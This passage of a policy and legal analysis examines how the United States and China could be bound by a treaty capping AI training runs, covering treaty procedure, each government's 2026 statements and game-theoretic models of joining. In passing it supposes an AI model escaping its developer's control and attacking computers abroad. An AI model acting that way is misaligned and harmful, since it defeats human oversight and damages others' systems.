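# Bringing the Leading AI Powers into Binding International Agreements

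## How a state becomes bound by an international agreement

International law rests largely on consent, so a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. This makes it difficult to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty. Very few states host the companies that build the most capable systems, and if those states refused a limit, it would not cover those systems. Whether such a state wants to join depends on bargaining. The procedures for joining and leaving determine who at home can block it from joining and how easily a later government can withdraw.

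Two states count as leading AI powers, the United States and China. A state counts if a limit on advanced AI would fail without it, either because its own developers would carry on or because its chip supply would let others do so. The United States easily meets this test, and China meets it because it is close behind. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a panel at which Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the United States keeps an advantage but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Taiwan and the Netherlands have no frontier developers of their own, though one could make a case for including them because advanced chipmaking depends on companies there. Britain and France have serious AI companies, but a limit could probably still work for some years without them.

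Suppose a group of states drafts a Compute Agreement, named for the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Each party promises that nobody on its territory, including its own government, will start a training run (the computation that produces a model) above a fixed size without first letting in foreign inspectors.

### From signature to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules on making treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement called an accord or a protocol can still be a treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for Congress, explains that American courts and the executive branch nonetheless treat much of it as customary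 law, meaning rules that bind states through their general practice. However, Stephen Rademaker testified to the Senate's foreign relations committee in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, the convention departs from custom in important respects.

Signature usually comes first. On a large treaty, it shows that a government approves of the text and intends to proceed, but it does not yet commit the state to the treaty's rules. Under article 18, however, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A president who had signed the Compute Agreement could still allow training runs above the limit, because the limit would not yet apply. It would be much harder to defend shipping a large stock of chips to a country outside the agreement so that the forbidden runs could go ahead there.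 Which acts the duty rules out is open to argument, and a state can easily end the duty, as the United States did in 2002 when it notified the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed in 2000.

A state commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it. It formally tells the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding, normally by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty's records. Accession has the same effect for a state that never signed, such as one that stayed out of the negotiations and decided to join years later. The convention also recognises "acceptance" and "approval", which have the same effect as ratification, but in China the choice of term can change which body decides.

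Even a state that has ratified a treaty does not have to carry it out until the treaty enters into force, and drafters normally write the conditions for that into the text. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* needed 35 ratifications, so although states first signed it in May 1969, it did not take effect until January 1980. The drafters of the Compute Agreement could ask for any twenty ratifications, or they could require that the United States and China be among the twenty. Requiring both protects each from being bound by the limit while its rival is not, but it also lets either one prevent the agreement from ever taking effect.

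If an agreement needs ratification by any twenty states, it can take effect without China, and it would not restrict which AI models China trains. Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that the state must accept such an obligation expressly and in writing. Amendments likewise bind, by default, only the parties that accept them.

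### Legal force and political promises

Governments also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding. American lawyers call these political commitments or non-binding instruments. A well-known example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states set out shared positions on borders, human rights and economic cooperation. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what the governments intend, not on the rank of the people who sign it. Under State Department rules, as Mulligan describes them, officials presume that an arrangement is legally binding unless its text or negotiating history clearly shows otherwise.

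The understanding that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 seems to be political rather than legally binding. The two governments issued separate statements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements use different names for the technology (the White House now writes "super intelligence"), and neither limits a model or a training run. An agreement to set up a communication channel can still be legally binding. The hot line between Washington and Moscow was set up under a formal agreement of 1963. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1996), which advises the executive branch on law, cites that agreement among security agreements that presidents made without the Senate.

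Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from how it is enforced. No international police force would close a data centre that broke the Compute Agreement. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1884, in a passage that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, that a treaty's enforcement depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that made it. If those fail, the injured state can protest, negotiate, seek redress and ultimately go to war.

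Breaching a binding agreement is a legal wrong for which other parties may claim redress, and the government at fault cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse. The state also remains bound after a change of government, until it leaves in a way that the treaty or general law allows. A political declaration can carry moral weight for a long time, but a new leader may drop it without breaking any law. Still, a binding agreement should not much reassure a state that doubts its rival will keep its word at all.

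### The three American routes

In international law, "treaty" covers every binding agreement between states. *International Agreements and U.S. Law* (Kirgis 1997) notes that the word regularly causes confusion in American domestic law, because lawyers there generally reserve it for agreements that go through the Senate. The rest are executive agreements, and commentators cited by Mulligan estimate that these make up more than 90 percent of the total. The choice between the two forms makes a large legal difference within the United States but none to Beijing, since the United States would owe the same duties under either.

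If the president submits the Compute Agreement to the Senate as a treaty, two thirds of the senators present must consent, so 34 can block it when all hundred are present. Opponents may not even need a vote, because the Senate can leave a treaty waiting for decades. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and the United States ratified it in 1988. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent. If they insisted on exempting the Defense Department's training runs, the president could not ratify without accepting that condition, and China would have to decide whether it still wanted the agreement. Similarly, in 1795 the Senate demanded the suspension of an article in the Jay Treaty that let Britain restrict American trade with the West Indies, and Britain accepted. The president, not the Senate, ratifies treaties, and can decline to do so even after the Senate consents.

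The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties, but it would probably vote on a law to carry out an AI treaty. Many treaty provisions bind the United States internationally, but American courts cannot apply them until Congress passes such a law. A commitment about what private companies may do with their own computers would almost certainly need one, with licences and penalties.

Both houses can instead approve the whole agreement by ordinary legislation, before or after the president concludes it. Lawyers call the result a congressional-executive agreement, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was one. The legislation needs only a simple majority in each house to pass, but Senate practice has long required 60 votes to end debate on most bills. This means 41 senators can often block the Compute Agreement on this route, as can a majority of the House. The route is still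 easier than finding 67 senators, but the 60-vote threshold narrows the difference.

Arms control offers a precedent for approval by both houses of Congress. President Nixon signed an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic offensive arms in May 1972, as part of the SALT I talks. He asked both houses to approve it, and they did so by joint resolution by the end of September. However, the agreement was a five-year stopgap, and a State Department lawyer wrote in 1988 that, with one exception, every significant arms control agreement of the previous few decades had gone to the Senate as a treaty. When the Senate approved the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1991 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. Courts have mostly stayed out of the dispute over which form an agreement must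 take. When opponents of NAFTA sued over its form, a federal appeals court held that the question was a political one.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote in either house. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form. Congress could not stop a president from signing the Compute Agreement this way. But when Congress opposes an agreement on a subject that the Constitution does not clearly give to the president alone, Mulligan finds it uncertain whether courts would give the agreement effect. A promise to warn Beijing about dangerous incidents would probably have a sound legal basis, but a promise to restrain private companies would have a weak one unless an existing statute already let the president regulate them. The Obama administration defended a few agreements, including the Minamata Convention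 on mercury, partly on the basis of existing statutes. Critics replied that the power to carry out an agreement does not include the power to make it.

Leaving an agreement takes fewer people than joining one. Presidents claim the power to end a treaty without returning to the Senate, as long as they follow the treaty's withdrawal terms. When Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, four Supreme Court justices called the matter a political question, and the Court has never settled it. A president can also end a sole executive agreement or a political commitment alone. In 2018, with NAFTA in mind, the Justice Department argued that the president may withdraw alone from agreements approved by both houses unless Congress restricted withdrawal in the statute. Other lawyers disagreed, and no court tested the claim.

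Given that qualification, Congress could use a law approving the Compute Agreement to forbid withdrawal without a further vote. That might make the agreement harder for one president to abandon than a Senate treaty with no such condition. Congress can also order an agreement ended, as it did in 1986 when it overrode President Reagan's veto and required the termination of an air services agreement with South Africa. A later statute can also override a treaty in domestic law, but the international obligation would remain, and the United States would be in breach of it.

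### Would a compute limit count as an arms limit?

Section 2573 of title 22 of the United States Code, which goes back to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, narrows these choices for some agreements. It bars action under that act "or any other Act" that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner, except through the treaty power or further legislation by Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel read it as accepting either a Senate treaty or a statute. Under that reading, the section only prevents the president from acting alone, and a president could still argue that an agreement resting purely on constitutional power is not action under any act.

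Whether section 2573 covers the Compute Agreement depends mostly on the word "armaments", which in its ordinary sense does not include commercial data centres. The text in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* gives some further support for reading the word narrowly. Section 2576, on sharing information within government, covers "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, so Congress had a broader phrase available but did not use it in section 2573. Congress also narrowed section 2573 in 1994 by adding a requirement of military significance.

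But armed forces use AI models, so a cap on training runs limits the models they can obtain. That effect is indirect when the cap applies only to companies. When the cap also covers the Defense Department's own runs for weapons or targeting, it limits armaments fairly directly, and a president who relied on sole authority would be taking a serious legal risk. The most likely reading is therefore that the section covers a limit on significant military runs but not a purely commercial one. Exempting the military would ease the problem in Washington, but the agreement offered to Beijing would then not cover the Pentagon. The statute may matter less than it first appears to, since a limit on private companies would probably need legislation anyway.

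### China's route

The Compute Agreement would face fewer separate votes in China. The law on treaty procedure, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), has the State Council, China's cabinet, conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of roughly 170 members that does the legislature's work between its yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies them in accordance with its decision. Article 10 of a newer statute, in China Daily's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), confirms the legislature's power to ratify treaties and to denounce (end) them.

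The committee decides on political treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and agreements whose parties have specified ratification. It would decide on the Compute Agreement if the text called for ratification. If the text called for "acceptance" instead, the State Council could decide alone under article 12 of the procedure law, though the government might well want the committee's vote anyway for such a large commitment.

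The Standing Committee can formally block the agreement, but a refusal would be surprising because the Communist Party's leadership would already have made up its mind. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* reports that new rules on the State Council's part in treaty-making took effect on 1 January 2023. The rules require officials to report treaties that involve vital national interests to the party's Central Committee before concluding them. A limit on AI training would surely qualify.

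The committee can also move fast. Xinhua's *Lawmakers to review draft law revisions, proposals* (2025) reported in late June that the committee was about to consider the convention founding the International Organization for Mediation, which states had signed in Hong Kong on 30 May. China had promoted that organisation, so this example is weak evidence of how quickly it would ratify an agreement that limits its own companies.

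Under article 19 of the procedure law, withdrawal follows the same steps as joining, with the necessary changes. If the Standing Committee ratified the Compute Agreement, it would also have to approve leaving it. No American president accepts an equivalent duty to go back to the Senate. But the committee is as unlikely to defy the party leadership over leaving as over joining, so this requirement gives the United States little protection if that leadership changes its mind. The more useful difference for a negotiator is that a Chinese signature on an agreement of this weight is a much better predictor of ratification than an American one, which is evidence of what one president wants and can still be followed by 34 senators refusing consent.

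## What the United States and China have accepted and refused on AI

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had accepted a binding international limit on how its developers build AI. The reasons each government gives matter for drafting an agreement. Drafters can rewrite a particular term that a government dislikes, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres, but if it does not want an obligation of any kind, they have to wait for its interests or its leaders to change.

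Public statements are an imperfect guide to whether a government rejects an agreement entirely or only some of its terms. A government that opposes any agreement may complain about one clause because that sounds more reasonable than refusing outright, and one that is willing to negotiate may denounce the whole idea as an opening position. Neither the United States nor China has publicly responded to a text as specific as the Compute Agreement, so outsiders have to guess which of its clauses each would reject.

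### The American objections

President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump told journalists that he "would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The Irish Times reported both speeches and Trump's remarks to journalists.

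In the reported passages from the two UN speeches, the speakers reject international authority over AI as such, and they would presumably also reject a world inspectorate with better-drafted powers. But both men seem to have had in mind arrangements run by the UN or by many states together. Their words may not cover an agreement between two governments whose own officials inspect each other. President Reagan pulled the United States out of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and three years later signed a treaty that let Soviet inspectors into American missile sites.

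Trump's remark about leading is a different objection. The word "integrate" suggests he was thinking of joint development or shared technology, which a limit on training runs does not require. Foreign inspectors would still learn something about American data centres, and drafters could try to address that by restricting what the inspectors see. The concern about losing the lead would be harder to address, because the front-runner would give up something by stopping at a cap even if no secrets leaked.

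Trump has also objected to AI rules on economic grounds. After meeting Xi again in November, he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This is the closest he has come to saying that he would accept an agreement on the right terms, though he may have meant rules that each country writes for itself. On the same trip, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

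Another of Trump's arguments might even favour a binding agreement. Before the September summit, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that he had resisted stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. That is a good reason not to restrain American companies alone, but a much weaker one against restraining both countries' companies at once, provided that Washington believes China would comply.

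The refusal is also the position of one administration. President Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* describes as legally binding, in September 2024. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November 2026 that lawmakers should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. Her view is probably far from the middle of either party. The Congress that takes office in January may also be harder on China than the president. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* expects Democrats to push for stricter controls on chip exports, which would not make Beijing more willing to sign.

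This administration's rejection of a global regulator looks firm. A narrow agreement with China alone seems unlikely for now, but Trump's objections are mostly about cost and the American lead, both of which could change.

### The Chinese objections

At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He said the UN had an important role in balancing AI's potential with its dangers and urged states to "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China has not declared any objection to international oversight of AI within the UN.

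China's support for a framework agreed by consensus is less of a commitment than it sounds. Under consensus, a text goes forward only if no state formally objects, so either China or the United States could block any provision it disliked. "Framework" can also mean either a treaty or a list of voluntary principles. And as long as the United States opposes the project, China can support it with little risk that anyone will soon ask Chinese companies to comply.

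Xi has spoken in similarly general terms. At the White House in September, he said the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Trump's account of China's position fits poorly with what Fu and Xi said in public.

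Chinese officials are more specific when they criticise other people's proposals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted the United States to cooperate with China on the pace but to keep restricting its purchases of the most advanced chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. These quotations, which ABC News carried, suggest that Beijing objected to the terms, under which China would slow down alongside a rival that continued to limit its access to chips. Drafters could respond by including chip access in the agreement, but they would then find it harder to win support in Washington.

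China also did not join the more than 20 leaders who endorsed a call by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president for mandatory safety testing of new models. So it supports global governance, but not every proposal for it. Its public objections are mostly to particular terms and to who sets them. That is only somewhat encouraging for anyone drafting an agreement, because no Chinese official has publicly named a limit that China would accept on its own developers.

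### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

China has signed one new agreement on AI, which it proposed itself. On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the number of founding members at 29, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela.

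Eight more states signed the WAICO agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records these signatures, which bring the total to at least 37. Georgia had also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, so at least one government sees no need to choose between a Chinese-led body and a European-led treaty. The United States has not signed the WAICO agreement.

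Published descriptions of the World AI Cooperation Organization contain little that would restrain anyone. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. When China was promoting the idea in 2025, the Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Neither account mentions a cap on training, a right of inspection or a duty to report accidents.

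The WAICO agreement is probably a binding treaty, since it creates an international organisation. But if WAICO resembles other organisations of its kind, members will only have to do things like contribute to its budget and follow its voting rules, and they will be free to ignore its guidelines. China's signature therefore shows that it will accept legal obligations to build an institution that it hosts, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on its own companies.

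It is also unclear whether the agreement is in force, since signatures alone are normally not enough. The ministry's announcement calls the signatories founding members but doesn't give a date of entry into force or the number of ratifications needed. The regional body counted 29 "member states" the day after the ceremony, but that may be loose wording.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a declaration on AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to join. It is a political arrangement that aims, according to The Irish Times, to make Western supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. Fu attacked it at the Security Council as the work of "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, and said every country should be free to choose its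 AI technology based on its own needs and the market.

Washington could join WAICO, at least on paper, because Ma said that membership would be open to any willing government. China has no comparable way into Pax Silica, which is meant to reduce dependence on China. But Pax Silica would matter much more to a limit on computing power, because its members include countries that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, while most of WAICO's members buy them from abroad. Fu's complaint also shows that Beijing would see any agreement that grew out of Pax Silica, even one with reasonable terms, as the product of a group that the United States had set up against it.

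### The military declaration that both declined

Reuters reported that the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, while 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it. The declaration's 20 principles affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. The summit was the third in a series on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023.

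The declaration was not legally binding, so neither government can have refused it simply to avoid a legal obligation. The central idea does not seem to have been the problem either, at least for Washington, which announced in November that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Something else about the text or the occasion put them off. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint agreements. That might explain the American refusal but does little to explain China's.

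The earlier summits fit this reading of the American position. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a similar non-binding "blueprint for action", and China did not. The United States changed its answer after it changed presidents, while China gave the same answer twice. (Formal talks on autonomous weapons run separately in Geneva.)

A state that refuses a political declaration may still accept a treaty. It may dislike vague principles that others can quote against it, yet prefer precise duties that also restrain its rival. But a state that will not publicly promise to test its military AI systems properly is unlikely to let foreigners inspect those systems.

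### The September channel and dialogue

The two governments have made more progress in bilateral talks. Their economic officials met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September and discussed sharing information on AI risks and early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The visit produced that channel and a regular dialogue.

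AI thus entered the talks through the officials who handle tariffs. This makes it easier to trade concessions on AI for concessions on other goods. It also means that people with experience of inspections and weapons limits may not take part.

The White House and Chinese State Council accounts of the September result agree on almost everything. In the texts that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints side by side, the White House puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". They differ slightly more over the technology's name. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not reflect that decision. In November, Washington again reported a shared decision that the Chinese text did not reflect, this time on something more important than a name.

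Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. If an American company lost control of a model that then attacked computers in China, for example, the published wording would allow Washington to call Beijing within the hour or wait a month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts in the report saw some value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

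The channel and the dialogue both seem to be political commitments rather than binding ones, but the dialogue has at least begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent as saying that the two countries had launched it (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 11 November 2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

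Bessent describes the agreement in two ways in the Reuters report that ran as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is broad enough to cover an air-defence system that picks out and shoots down an incoming missile faster than a person can react. The second would not restrict that system, or any small strike, as long as somebody had approved the operation as a whole. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also asks whether a commander must confirm each attack or only the operation, and says that the American administration has not answered.

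The Chinese account is different. Global Times (2026), drawing on Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That passage does not mention military systems, and according to Centrum.cz, the Foreign Ministry's report of the meeting does not mention limits on them either. VOA reports that no written statement from either side after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

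Xi's sentence could be read as a general statement of Bessent's version, but it also matches what Chinese officials had been saying about civilian AI for months. The Chinese government may have left out the military part because it had agreed to less than Bessent claimed, or because it did not want a public rule for its armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which would be a reason to avoid such a rule.

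The Shenzhen understanding is best treated as a political commitment at most, and possibly as one official's summary of a conversation. An unwritten agreement can be binding in principle, since article 3 of the Vienna Convention leaves its legal force open, but only if both governments intend a legal obligation. A result that only one of them mentions is poor evidence of that intent.

An earlier agreement was also non-binding and covered far less, but it was better documented. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts, so each can at least quote the other's words.

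The understanding doesn't seem to require much change from the United States either. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, and nothing Bessent said would obviously prevent it. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead. An agreement to limit training runs would necessarily affect that competition.

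### The G20 in Miami

The presidents' next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They have tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to discuss, and neither government has announced a plan for a new agreement on AI.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to agree on common AI standards, in what he calls a "pact", at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells reporting by Politico, says he would need American and Chinese approval and will probably start private talks instead of making any substantial move in Miami. Few people know what form the pact would take. G20 commitments are usually political,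 which might make this one easier for Washington to accept. However, neither power backed the text at A Coruña, even though it had no legal force.

The table sets out where the two governments stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding? | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Signed under Biden, not ratified | Not signed |
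| Pax Silica (December 2025) | No | Founded and leads it | Outside it and opposed to it |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (February 2026) | No | Declined to sign | Declined to sign |
| Agreement founding WAICO (July 2026) | Probably, once in force; no known limits on AI development | Not signed | Proposed and signed it; hosts the organisation |
| AI incident channel and dialogue (September 2026) | No | Agreed, in a written statement | Agreed, in a written statement |
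| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No sign that it is; no published text | Announced by Bessent in an interview | Written account mentions human control of AI but not military use |
| Global framework through the UN (no agreed text) | Undecided | Opposed to global governance of AI | In favour, if based on consensus |
| British "pact" for the G20 (planned for 2027) | Undecided, probably not | No commitment; resists international regulation | No commitment |

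## When joining pays for the state in the lead

A government has a reason to join an agreement if it expects to do better inside than outside, given what other states will do in each case. This is the participation condition. Once it has joined, it has a reason to keep its word if it does better by obeying than by cheating, which is the compliance condition.

Trump's remark that he would rather not integrate while America leads is about participation. His adviser David Sacks was talking about compliance when he said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The two conditions are connected, because if Washington expects Beijing to cheat, it sees less value in a joint limit and becomes less willing to join.

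Conversely, the economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty that secures participation needs no further threat to secure compliance. A member can gain no more by cheating than by behaving as a non-member, so a threat large enough to keep a state from staying out is also large enough to stop it from cheating. This assumes that the other members can see the violation. A state that leaves the Compute Agreement has to announce it, while one that hides a training run may gain for months before anyone responds, so the threat that secures participation in an AI agreement probably can't be relied on to secure compliance too.

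### The entry game

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on tamper-resistant devices for AI chips, put both decisions into a simple game between two major powers. The game has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the AI race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C). If U(W) is 2, a state values winning twice as much as shared restraint.
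- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as losing control of AI systems or a war between the racing powers.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. A state does better by cooperating when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

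The left side is what the state can expect from racing, and the right side is what it gets from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as another round of the same game, in which staying out replaces defecting and the leader starts with a higher chance of winning.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. Cooperation is then the better choice for any state whose chance of winning is below about 74 percent. The 10 percent figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and on the assumption that the danger would be greater without coordination. The value of 1.5 has less support. They chose it as a balance between a state that always wants more territory and resources and one that is mostly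 content with what it has.

At these values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would stay out. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that joining may still be worthwhile for such a leader given plausible values, which is true, but not at the values in their own example. The leader becomes indifferent when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 17 percent. If it believes the chance is 20 percent, racing is worth only 0.96, and it should join.

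Aarne and Petrie also write that cooperation is stable, however likely the defector is to win, once P(doom) exceeds 1 / U(W). This shortcut does not follow from their inequality, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1 / U(W). If winning is worth 4, the shortcut puts the threshold at a 25 percent chance of catastrophe when it should be 75 percent. It therefore makes cooperation look much too easy when the prize is large.

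A concession by the state that is behind can make joining worthwhile for the leader. Suppose China accepted a lower limit for its own companies, and this raised the agreement's value to the United States from 1 to 1.1. In the example, the United States would then join if the chance of catastrophe were about 8 percent or higher, down from 17 percent without the concession. If the concession raised the value to 1.2, the United States would gain nothing by racing, even if it thought the race was perfectly safe.

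The table applies the inequality to other cases. Each entry gives the chance of catastrophe above which the leader does better by joining.

| Value of winning | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 80% chance, agreement worth 1.1 | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Joins at any level of danger | 17% | 8% | 30% |
| 2 | Joins at any level above zero | 38% | 31% | 47% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 54% | 65% |

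The laggard in the original example could concede a lot and still do better than by racing. With a 20 percent chance of winning, it expects only 0.27 from racing, against 1 from an equal agreement. Together the two states would get 2 from the agreement and 1.35 from the race. But if winning is worth more than about 2.2, the two states together expect more from racing than from the agreement, and no concession can satisfy both. Even below that level, a deal can fail because a concession that hurts China a lot may benefit the United States only a little.

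All these numbers are beliefs, and the two governments may disagree about them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and Beijing puts its own at 40 percent, at least one is wrong, but both will ask for better terms. When winning is worth 2 and the danger is 10 percent, those two beliefs rule out any deal.

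Some of the game's assumptions also favor the agreement. One is that joining removes the danger entirely. If the agreement left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the 80 percent leader would join only if it believed the race carried at least about a 21 percent chance, rather than 17. Another is that losing to a rival is no better than destruction. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this would make racing somewhat more attractive.

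### Large agreements and shallow ones

The entry game has two players, but most treaties have many more. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so states stay in only if it suits them. He gives a worked example in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

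Ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each one's net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where Q is the total pollution cut by all ten, q is the amount it cuts itself, w is 10 and c is 0.25. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because each further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Members of an agreement also count each other's gains, so they cut more. With three members, each cuts 120 units and ends up with 4,600, while each outsider ends up with 6,200 because it gets the same cleaner air but cuts less. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 20,000, but any one of them could leave and get 32,600.

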